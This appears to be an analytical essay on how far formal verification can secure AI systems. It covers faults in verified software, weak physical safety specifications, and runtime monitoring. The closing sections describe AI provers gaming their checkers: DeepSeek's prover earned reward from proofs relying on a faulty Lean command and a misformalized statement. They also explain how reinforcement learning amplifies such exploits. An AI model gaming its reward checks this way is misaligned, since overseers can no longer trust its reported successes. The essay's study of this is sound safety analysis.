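AI-written proof checkers can fail in the same places. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers for solver answers and prove the checkers correct, with no human reading the code or the proofs. An independent review found that two of the system's input readers split a specially made symbol differently, which let a false answer be certified. Testing also showed that if someone swapped the commands for accepting and rejecting a proof, the altered checker would still pass verification but print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents' own tests had passed in both cases. Philipp has since closed both gaps,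 but they show that proving a checker's logic correct is not enough if the checker misreads its input or prints the wrong verdict.

The original proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct (Klein, 2009). Automatic tools now verify the compiler's output on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct there. According to the developers' *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code. They also assume that devices that access memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.

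One of seL4's assumptions is known to be false. Its proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. The model omits timing, so an attacker who measures how long operations take may learn something that the theorem appears to rule out. The developers acknowledge this, and the theorem is still valid for the channels in the model. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead of the proof checker, because the assumptions are "much more likely to cause problems". This is their judgment rather than a count of failures, but it agrees with what the testers found elsewhere.

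### Wrong specifications next to correct code

Faults in specifications were less common and mostly did no harm because the code did more than the specification required, which is not very reassuring. For example, IronFleet's servers recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification never required the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug because, in their view, the property they had proved does not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Both sides may be right about the definition, but an application that expected each request to be handled exactly once could still return wrong results.

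Chapar's specification fault was simpler. A test program was supposed to check that a photo was available whenever a post about it was. Instead it checked that the post existed, inside a branch that ran only if the post existed, so the check could never fail.

Monniaux and Boulmé report a subtler fault in CompCert's specification, which lists the registers (small storage slots in the processor) that each instruction may overwrite. For several kinds of processor, the list was incomplete. No wrong code seems to have resulted, because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the unlisted registers. Adding a common optimization on two of those processors, however, would have made CompCert produce wrong programs "though all proofs would go through". An earlier fault in the specification did produce bad instructions. The formal description of PowerPC processors omitted a limit on the size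 of a number inside an instruction, and Yang and colleagues found two bugs in which CompCert exceeded it. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the oversized numbers.

The most disputed recent case concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen that includes ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. On 12 February 2026, Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three bugs in response. Symbolic Software sells security services and was already quarrelling with Cryspen over earlier bug reports, but outsiders can check the errors.

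One of them was in the formula for decompression, which turns a small number $y$ of $d$ bits back into a number below 3,329. The standard requires

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The first error was that the specification had 1,664 in place of $2^{d-1}$, apparently copied from the compression formula just above it. For $d=1$ and $y=0$, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The second error left out a step that converts a polynomial from one representation to another, so the specification added two polynomials in different representations. In both cases the running code was correct. An attempt to prove fully that the code matched the specification would have failed and revealed the mistake. But the developers had set the verifier to accept that part without proof, so both errors remained for about 18 months.

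Bhargavan's earlier library, HACL*, had a better record. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, it has had two errors in its high-level specifications and more in the unverified code that adapts it to different platforms.

The specifications for IronFleet, CompCert and libcrux would all have allowed wrong code, but the code was mostly correct anyway. The programmers knew what the software was supposed to do and did not rely on the specification alone. A safety gate would lose this protection if an AI system chose its actions purely to satisfy the specification.

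### Proof tools that reported success without checking

The most serious fault in the distributed systems was in NuBuild, the build tool that IronFleet's developers used to run the verifier on each source file and stop if anything failed. The verifier printed a summary with the number of errors, then a second message if the underlying solver had crashed, but NuBuild stopped reading after the summary. If the solver crashed immediately, the summary listed no errors, so NuBuild reported success and built the program. The solver shipped with IronFleet did crash immediately, because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. As a result, IronFleet's tools accepted every program, including one that asserted False.

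In a related fault, the verifier reported that it had found no errors if a user interrupted the check from the keyboard. Fonseca and colleagues point out that neither critical fault was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. This is weak evidence of how sound that part is, though, because they had excluded it from the study.

Any working checker would also have caught the third libcrux error. According to a lemma (a minor theorem used in a larger proof), certain 12-bit numbers all fit into a single bit. This is false, because these numbers go up to 4,095. But Cryspen's build skipped the proofs in slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no setting in the code repository that turned them back on. The documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

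Philipp found a fault in the logic of lrat-check, an unverified checker for solver proofs. It accepts a claim of contradiction with no reasons behind it. The verified checkers in the same experiment rejected every such proof. Monniaux and Boulmé acknowledge Rocq's history of critical bugs, but think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers could have triggered one by accident and then missed the result in testing.

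### Counting the faults

The table below sorts 39 faults by location. It omits a handful of CompCert crashes, because Yang and colleagues do not say where the crashes came from, and seL4, whose list contains assumptions, not failures. The cryptography figures come from *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. Of the other four, three were the ones Symbolic Software had published, and the fourth was a wrong specification of multiplication in a digital-signature scheme.

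| Software | Checker or proof tool | Wrong specification | Missing specification | Unverified surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, tested with Csmith | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 3 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 1 | 27 |

The boundary between the last two columns is a matter of judgment. Lean-zip's parser counts as a missing specification because it was part of the program and nobody had stated what it should do, but much the same is true of CompCert's old front end. Verdi's stack overflow could also go in either column.

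By this count, unverified surroundings caused 69 percent of the faults. Wrong or missing specifications caused eight and faulty proof tools caused four, a difference too small to settle which is the greater danger.

The ratio changes a great deal if a failed assumption about the verified code's environment counts as a fault in the formal statement, as a false world model does. Chapar's proof was valid, but its servers gave inconsistent answers because the proof assumed that the network never duplicated packets, and the real network did. Fonseca and colleagues trace all 11 shim bugs to similar mismatches between assumptions in the verified code and the shim's actual behavior. CompCert's theorem likewise assumed that the front end had read the program correctly, and lean-zip's theorems assume a working runtime. Some of the nine cryptographic faults were in code that no proof relied on, but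 those are missing specifications, so they also count as faults in the formal statement. The total becomes 35 faults in the formal statement and four in proof tools.

A perfect checker would have prevented at most four of the 39 faults, and this is the useful number for comparing the two sources of risk. One of the four, the mismatched solver libraries, would have done no more than stop verification if NuBuild had noticed the crash. The count is the same whether the other faults are attributed to the statement that was proved or to the surrounding code. That attribution is open to dispute, since the easiest repair is often to fix the code and leave the statement alone. Chapar's developers suggested repairs of both kinds. They could stop using UDP or add acknowledgments, which would make the assumption true, or they could include reordered messages in the model, which would change what they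 had to prove.

The fault in Lean's runtime could arguably go in either column, because proof checkers also run on software like this. One of the September kernel bugs was in the same layer. Moving the runtime fault would make the count 34 to 5.

The 35-to-4 ratio is evidence that invalid proofs have caused honest developers very little trouble, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of how sound proof checkers are. None of these four searches targeted the kernel of a proof assistant, and the AI searches of 2026 showed how much a deliberate search can find. The studies also used different methods, and the libcrux count comes from one side of a dispute, because Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software.

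Faults in the surroundings also did more damage than specification faults. Six of the seven specification faults led to no known wrong result, because the code was correct or the assembler caught the problem. Faults in the surroundings caused data loss and broke decryption, and nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Based on this record, an engineer with a limited budget would do best to test the assumptions that connect the proof to everything outside it.

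This is often feasible for software. The interface code in the distributed systems was typically a few hundred lines long, and once Fonseca and colleagues knew what to look for, they built tests that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But a self-driving car's surroundings include its brakes, the road surface and other drivers, which cannot be fuzzed a hundred million times.

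## Why might specifications of physical safety be systematically weak?

A formal specification about brakes, roads and drivers can be too strict, which blocks some safe actions, or too weak, which allows some harmful ones. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly argue that physical specifications are hard to write. That alone would not make specification errors the binding risk, because many of the errors might only cause inconvenience. The more worrying claim is that physical specifications tend to be too weak.

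The mathematical audits give mixed evidence on whether specifications tend to be too weak. Errors in the miniF2F benchmark made problems too easy about ten times as often as they made them impossible, but only 3 of the 14 unfaithful statements in the DeepMind sample were weaker than intended. The argument that physical specifications tend to be weak therefore rests mainly on how people model physical systems.

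### The part that a proof covers

Let $R$ be everything that a real system might do, $M$ everything that its world model allows, $S$ everything that the specification accepts, and $G$ everything that is in fact safe. The system is safe if

$$R \subseteq M \subseteq S \subseteq G$$

A proof shows only that the specification accepts everything the model allows. It does not guarantee safety if the real system can do something the model leaves out, or if the specification accepts something harmful.

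Suppose the prover cannot establish the middle link. The engineers can redesign the system, which is slow and expensive. They can also drop some awkward behaviour from $M$, or accept more outcomes in $S$. Both shortcuts make the proof easier, but each makes a link that nobody proves less likely to hold. Engineers can take these shortcuts in good faith, for example because they believe that the awkward behaviour never happens.

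Testing probably adds to the imbalance. A specification that is too strict makes the car brake for no reason, and customers complain the same day, while one that is too weak causes no trouble until the car meets the rare situation it should have covered. Suppose, for illustration, that a team makes 100 errors, half in each direction, and before release finds 90 percent of the strict ones but only 30 percent of the weak ones. Then 5 strict errors and 35 weak ones remain. Any team that notices strict errors more easily will end up with a similar imbalance.

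In 1988, long before anyone proposed to control AI systems with proofs, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the term is ambiguous. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program runs on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Fetzer concluded that completely reliable verification of programs is impossible even in theory.

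Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this objection only works against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models. Newton's laws fail for electrons and black holes, but they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. seL4's developers still test their verified kernel, partly to confirm that its interface does what they intended.

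Fetzer was right that nobody can prove $R \subseteq M$, because $R$ is not a mathematical object. But engineers need to know how often a real system departs from its model, and his argument doesn't help them estimate that. A processor running a program does so very rarely. Guaranteed-safe AI would extend the model from the processor to the road, the weather and other people, where we have much less reason to be confident in it. Paulson also notes that computer scientists, unlike physicists, often make simplifying assumptions that everyone knows are wrong, for example that the hardware never fails.

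Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis, makes a modern version of the complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The objection is that a world model moves the safety problem without solving it, because the developer now has to convince people that the model matches the world closely enough, instead of convincing them directly that the AI system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each failure would or would not happen.

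Moving a problem into an explicit model can be worthwhile because people can read and criticize the model, which they can hardly do with a neural network's weights. But this helps only if readers notice what the model leaves out, and the same is true of a list of threats.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives more specific reasons to expect trouble with the left link. Dickson argues that proofs about physical systems will at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods. The threats that worry people most involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely and whose starting state nobody can measure. Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson's best evidence is the self-driving car. Its makers have every commercial reason to want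 a proof that it will not crash, and they have spent heavily on safety, but no car comes with such a proof.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with this before it reached superintelligence. AI systems have improved enormously since then, most visibly at finding proofs, but Dickson had already expected progress there. Dickson's doubt was about models and specifications, where an AI system has no kernel to check whether it has got them right.

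### Undefined harm and forgotten harm

Proving that a system meets its specification shows that the system is safe only if the specification rules out harm, and harm has no generally accepted formal definition. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that should not misinform anyone. A genuine photograph can mislead people badly when presented out of context. A specification that forbids only fake images would allow that photograph, while one that forbids every image that could mislead would ban most news photography. An engineer who has to write a precise specification will be tempted to forbid only fakes, because that rule at least refers to a property of the image.

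Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme on this approach, suggests comparing harm with what would have happened anyway. A specification could limit how much an action raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no action}) \le \delta$$

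where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable increase. This avoids blaming an AI system for harm that it could not prevent, but somebody still has to define both "harm" and "no action". Suppose a pedestrian is standing in front of a moving car. If "no action" means that the car rolls on at its present speed, the pedestrian gets hit in the comparison case too. Rolling on then adds no harm, and the specification permits it. If "no action" means that the car brakes to a stop, the same formula forbids rolling on. Ammann treats such choices as partly political and wants the people they affect to have a say in them.

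Even with an agreed definition of harm, people forget ways in which it can happen. Safety specifications often consist of a list of forbidden outcomes:

$$\neg H_1 \wedge \neg H_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg H_k$$

Leaving an item off this list can only make the specification weaker. This is the clearest reason to expect specifications to err on the weak side, and it holds whatever anyone's motives are.

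The accident handbook *What Went Wrong?* describes, in its chapter *Control*, a site that relied on its water supply for firefighting. An alarm sounded if the water pressure fell, so that another supply could take over. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. A proof that the alarm always sounded at low pressure would have been valid, but the designers wanted an alarm for loss of the water supply and had specified one for low pressure, which usually accompanies it.

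Bridges can fail from causes other than the loads engineers usually calculate. In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six people. A valid proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have prevented the collapse.

One could try to prove instead that a ship will not lose power, but the result depends on how detailed the model of the ship is. In an ordinary circuit diagram, a power source never fails, so the proof is trivial. At the level of basic physics, a ship is far too complicated for any proof. Somebody has to choose a level in between, and a level at which the proof succeeds may well leave out the failures that are hard to handle.

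An engineer can reverse the effect of forgetting by listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. If a car may enter a stretch of road only when its sensors show that the road is empty, forgetting about cyclists makes no difference, because a road with a cyclist on it is not empty. This form of specification is much safer, and Ammann favours something like it, marking out the states a system may enter. But it protects only against forgotten values of variables already in the model. If the model has no variable for black ice, neither kind of list can account for it.

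Engineers also choose modest statements because those are the ones they can prove. Dickson describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software and programming faults made up about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent. The statement is weak only if it is read as a guarantee of a safe landing, which the laboratory never claimed it was.

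### Stopping on ice

A braking car shows how a false assumption differs from a weak property. Friction between the tyres and a level road can supply a force of at most $\mu m g$ on a car of mass $m$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The greatest possible deceleration is therefore $\mu g$, and a car travelling at speed $v$ needs at least this distance to stop:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

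Suppose the specification requires the car to be able to stop within the 30 metres of visible road. At 20 m/s on a dry road, where $\mu$ is about 0.7, the car needs about 29 metres, so a prover can easily show that the speed is acceptable. On ice, $\mu$ may be only 0.1, and the car would then need about 204 metres. It would still be travelling at 18.5 m/s after 29 metres.

The error here is in the world model, which falsely assumes that $\mu$ is at least 0.7. The specification is sensible, since a car should be able to stop within the visible distance. The earlier toy example made a similar assumption when it let the car decelerate at 5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.51.

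The engineers could assume $\mu = 0.1$ everywhere. A stop within 29 metres then allows a speed of only

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.1 \times 9.81 \times 29.1} \approx 7.6 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 27 km/h, on a dry road in July as well as on ice. (Even this is not a strict bound, because wet ice can be more slippery.) Few people would buy the car. The manufacturer therefore has a strong incentive to assume more friction, which makes the proof cover a faster car and the assumption more likely to be false.

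A better car would estimate the friction and adjust its speed. The proof would then need a new assumption, that the estimate never exceeds the true friction of the road ahead. This is a large improvement, because engineers can test a sensor in many conditions. But measuring friction under the car's wheels still gives little information about an icy patch 20 metres ahead.

A weak property can allow a collision even when every assumption is true, as with the merging cyclist in the toy example. If the specification forbids only hitting the car ahead, the gate can open on a dry road while a pedestrian is stepping into it.

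Comparing the car's measurements with the model's predictions can expose a false assumption but need not expose a weak property. On ice, the car slows much less than the model predicts as soon as it brakes, so its measurements show that the model is wrong. With a weak property, the car can hit the pedestrian while every measurement agrees with the model.

### The argument over DNA-synthesis machines

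Laboratories use DNA-synthesis machines to make genetic sequences to order, and biosecurity experts worry that somebody will use one to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed applying provable safety to these machines. Much of the argument that followed arose because people had different specifications in mind.

Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes the proposal to mean that a machine must prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40 percent of the RNA in humans is still unknown. Dickson agrees that such a proof is out of reach. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36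 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm.

A comment published with *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that nobody proposed what Dickson attacks. According to the comment, the actual proposal was narrower and included "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Omohundro has likewise replied that working out which DNA sequences are safe is not one of the easy problems he and Tegmark have in mind. They mainly want proofs for more mundane things, such as software and hardware that an attacker cannot exploit.

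The narrower version is far more believable. A machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and engineers could plausibly prove that its software never skips the comparison. But such a list does not cover novel viruses, which are a large part of what worries people about AI in biology. This defence makes the proposal feasible by weakening the specification, as we would expect from the argument about physical specifications.

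To infect a person, a virus needs its proteins to get it into human cells. Ammann has therefore sketched a checker that could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, instead of simulating a whole body. A sequence passes if no combination lets the virus in. The check is deliberately too strict in one respect, because it would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that this check is too hard for current technology.

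| The machine will make a sequence only if | Could anyone prove it now? | What the specification leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| it is harmless to humans | No | Nothing, if people could define harm |
| it cannot help a virus enter human cells | No | Harm by other routes |
| it does not match a listed pathogen | Plausibly | Every pathogen not on the list |

Ammann's version shows that a specification can be too strict and too weak at once. It would reject useful medicines, but it covers only one route to harm and gives no protection against others. Dickson points out that a sequence might also do damage if somebody inserted it directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool.

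Dickson raises another difficulty for all three versions. Even if a proof is correct, whoever relies on it has to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. Checking this could require repeated physical inspections. Proponents hope that cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware will help, and Ammann lists the problem among those the British programme still has to work on.

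### What caused 34 control-system accidents

Accident investigators have some data on how often specifications are at fault in ordinary control systems. *Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analyses incidents involving such systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share for each primary cause, and we can estimate the number of incidents from these shares.

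| Primary cause | Share | Incidents (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A proof that a system meets its specification mostly addresses faults in design and implementation, which caused about 5 of the 34 incidents. It would not have prevented the 15 caused by an inadequate specification. Later changes and poor maintenance can also defeat a proof, because the plant no longer matches the one the engineers modelled. If these count as faults in the formal statement, along with inadequate specifications, such faults could account for as many as 27 of the 34 incidents. The share that a proof could have prevented is close to Dickson's figure of about 20 percent for software faults in Mars missions, although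 the two analyses cover very different machines.

With only 34 incidents, the true share for specifications could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent, even if the incidents were a random sample, and investigators rarely write up incidents at random. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, though HSE maintains that its lessons are still valid. The specification category is also broad. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design* says it includes both what the system must do and how reliable it must be, and describes the 44 percent as cases where someone specified the wrong equipment. Some of those faults might never have appeared in a formal specification.

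Accident data also cannot show that specifications tend to be too weak, because they don't count the specifications that were too strict. A control system with too strict a specification shuts down the plant unnecessarily, which is annoying and expensive but not an accident. The figures are still good evidence that inadequate specifications cause a lot of harm.

### Conservative models and their price

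Ammann has answered many of these criticisms, partly by narrowing the claim to areas that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Guaranteed-safe AI does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Together, many narrow uses could still be important, for instance by making it harder for a rogue AI system to attack infrastructure.

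Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when somebody questions feasibility, but about the dangers of powerful near-future AI when they explain why the work matters. The complaint seems fair as a criticism of the larger claims, but it is a weak objection to using proofs in an electricity grid.

Ammann argues that, within a suitable domain, engineers can use an inexact model as long as it errs in the safe direction. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature itself. In the notation above, the engineers make $M$ large enough to contain $R$ with a margin. This works directly against the tendency towards weak statements, and structural engineers already do something similar when they add safety margins. Omohundro points out that people use some five million bridges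 every day, and that collapses are rare enough to make the news.

In the braking example, such caution limits the car's speed, and the limit drops as the engineers become cautious about more things. In a fully conservative model, anyone on the pavement could step out at any moment. If a person could appear 5 metres ahead, a car on a dry road may travel at no more than 8.3 m/s, even with brakes that respond instantly. If the road might also be icy, the limit is 3.1 m/s, about jogging pace. A manufacturer that wants a faster car has to assume something about how people behave, and such assumptions are hard to justify. Critics have asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology, and nobody seems to have a good answer yet.

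A safety margin protects only against errors in quantities that someone thought to include. For example, a stronger road deck would not have helped Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge when a ship hit its pier.

Proponents simplify the task by modelling only the variables that matter for safety. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting how people will use it. A specification such as "the AI system never tampers with this sensor" might also need only a modest model. This approach works well if engineers can draw a boundary around the relevant part of the world, but badly for something like misinformation, where the harm depends on who reads a message and what they do with it.

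Models that AI systems learn from data will not automatically supply what is missing. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that developers build most of these models for prediction, and that the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the model. A model that predicts what usually happens may also fail to predict what would happen if something changed. For example, if drivers slow down in fog, past records may show few crashes in fog. A model trained on those records may correctly predict that fog is fairly safe for these drivers, but be badly wrong about an AI system that does not slow down.

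The remaining reply is to monitor the system while it runs. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers the combination. The monitor compares incoming observations with the world model, and if they don't match, the backup takes over. In one version, the proof has to show only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next step or two, which is much easier than proving that the main controller is safe indefinitely.

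Monitoring answers part of Dickson's criticism, because a guarantee over a short period is useful if the system can renew it or stop. How much monitoring helps depends on when the observations start to disagree with the model. If a car detects ice only when it brakes, it is too late, because braking was the backup plan. A thermometer or a warning from a car further ahead might reveal the ice in time. If the specified property is weak, like the one that ignored the pedestrian, the observations may never disagree with the model.

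Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but adds that it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This is a reasonable objection to the word "guarantee", which suggests more than the proponents usually mean. The proof holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring is a sensible way to check whether it is.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, was supposed to test much of this in practice. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, whose name comes first on the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to let AI systems control or manage things like energy networks behind a verified "gatekeeper", with quantitative safety guarantees.

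The plan changed in late 2025. The programme cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialized AI for the work because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for projects that combine software with physical systems, though it let the first-round projects continue, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director.

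Dalrymple's stated reasons for this were that AI was advancing quickly, so the programme needed results sooner, and that results come faster in information technology. He was not admitting that physical specifications are too hard. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The firewall might do a lot of good, but its specification would be about network traffic, which engineers can define far more precisely than safe driving. The programme's main precedent, an earlier American military research programme, also verified software. According to Ammann, it put verified components such as seL4 on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by security testers. The proofs covered only the software and gave no guarantee about the flight.

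ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* presents a project on the supply of medicines as its example from the physical economy. The project team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, identified the most promising uses, and is now building and testing tools with companies. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed active and finished theory projects, many of them about representing uncertainty, and funding for cybersecurity work was still open. None of the results described there is a physical system running under a proved safety guarantee, so the programme has produced theory and tools but has not yet tested whether conservative physical models can be both safe and useful.

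Ammann's view of where the difficulty lies is fairly close to the critics'. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases in specifications before a system relies on them.

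## What does optimization pressure do to each kind of error?

Engineers who write weak specifications usually do so by accident, and people who use those specifications in proofs usually want the system to work. Training, however, rewards an AI prover whenever the checker accepts its output, whatever the reason. This optimization pressure can lead the prover to routinely exploit a fault that honest users almost never encounter.

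### From one in a million to routine

Suppose that each attempt has a small probability $p$ of hitting a fault that earns an undeserved acceptance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts hits it is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is one in a million. A mathematician who checks a thousand proofs then has a 0.1 percent chance of meeting the fault, while a program that makes a million attempts has about a 63 percent chance. Provers reach a million attempts quickly. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run with 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per step, or a million attempts in about 122 steps.

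Training is worse than this formula suggests, because the attempts are not independent. In ordinary use, finding an exploit doesn't make a prover more likely to use it again, but in training the reward does. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each rewarded hit doubles the exploit's probability. The first hit takes a million attempts on average, the second 500,000, the third 250,000, and so on. After 19 hits, which take just under two million attempts on average, the model would use the exploit more than half the time. With independent sampling, the same number of attempts would produce about two hits.

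How strongly a reward reinforces an exploit depends on how the other attempts did. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization, compares attempts at the same problem. Attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not, and the training strengthens or weakens that attempt in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

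If 16 of the 32 attempts succeed, $A$ is 1 for each success. If only one succeeds, $A$ is $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6, for that one. An exploit therefore gets its strongest reinforcement on a problem where every honest attempt fails. On a false theorem, only exploits can receive a reward.

Ren and colleagues trained only on problems that their model found hard but could already solve, which should have removed most false theorems. But if "could solve" meant that Lean had accepted a proof, the filter would have kept any false theorem for which the model already had an exploit.

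### One kernel, a hundred specifications

Optimization pressure also acts on gaps in specifications, but repairing one gap leaves the others open unless they come from a shared definition. By contrast, all users of a proof assistant rely on the same kernel, so repairing a fault in it protects every theorem at once. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an organization writes 100 new specifications, each with a 5 percent chance of containing a serious gap. On average, five will have one, and the chance that none does is only 0.6 percent. The next 100 specifications will add about five more with gaps, on average.

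A kernel fault, while it lasts, gives the prover far more power than a specification gap does, because it lets the prover prove any statement. By contrast, a specification that omits pedestrians still forbids ramming the car ahead.

However, a proof that exploits a kernel fault contains a step that breaks the rules of the logic, so a checker without that fault can reject it, either immediately or when someone rechecks the stored proof later. A proof that exploits a specification gap is valid, so every sound checker accepts it, and adding more kernels does not reduce the risk.

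Specification gaps are probably also easier to exploit. A prover usually has to construct a strange object that no ordinary user would write to make a kernel accept an invalid proof, but it can often satisfy a weak specification by doing less than the intended task requires. The sorting program that returns an empty list is shorter than a real one and has a shorter proof, so a search for any accepted answer is likely to reach it first.

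### DeepSeek's thirteen extra problems

A prover exploited a fault in the proof assistant Lean in 2025, yet some researchers have assumed that provers cannot game a proof assistant. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) calls a proof assistant's rewards "perfectly accurate", unlike the scores of learned reward models, which training can exploit.

DeepSeek built its 2025 prover in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which are taken from an American university competition. To the team's surprise, the small model solved 13 problems that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues presented this as "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and traced it to an unusual way of reasoning about the sizes of finite sets, which the large model did not use.

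At least some of these solutions were not proofs, because they relied on the search command that could silently leave a gap. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected proofs, including two of the small model's Putnam solutions, and traced the fault to Lean's front end. Ren and colleagues had printed two of the small model's Putnam proofs as examples, and both use that command for a decisive step.

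In hindsight, the scores were suspicious. With 1,024 attempts per problem and no written reasoning, the small model solved 23 problems. The large model solved 16 in the same mode, and the small model solved 11 when it reasoned first. It is hard to tell from these scores whether training taught the small model to rely on the faulty command or whether the pattern turned up often enough among so many attempts.

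The model may not have been trying to cheat. Rute pointed out in a later discussion that nobody had seen its reasoning, and that the model might have treated the step as legitimate. The one affected proof from the miniF2F benchmark had a gap, but the inequality it was meant to prove is true and well known. Rewarding accepted proofs reinforces a bad step in either case.

The same prover also seems to have benefited from an incorrect formal statement. According to InfoQ (2025), Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, raised concerns about possible misformalized examples and hidden gaps in the Putnam proofs. A Lean user then reported a miniF2F problem whose formal statement was faulty. DeepSeek's prover had apparently exploited the fault, and a rival prover, Kimina, had not solved the problem.

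### Would a better checker end the problem?

The DeepSeek case started an argument among Lean users. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), a pseudonymous contributor to Lean's chat forum, predicted a constant arms race. With enough exploration, a model would find a flaw in its checker, and training would then reinforce exploiting it. Nobody would be notified, because a successful exploit looks like progress.

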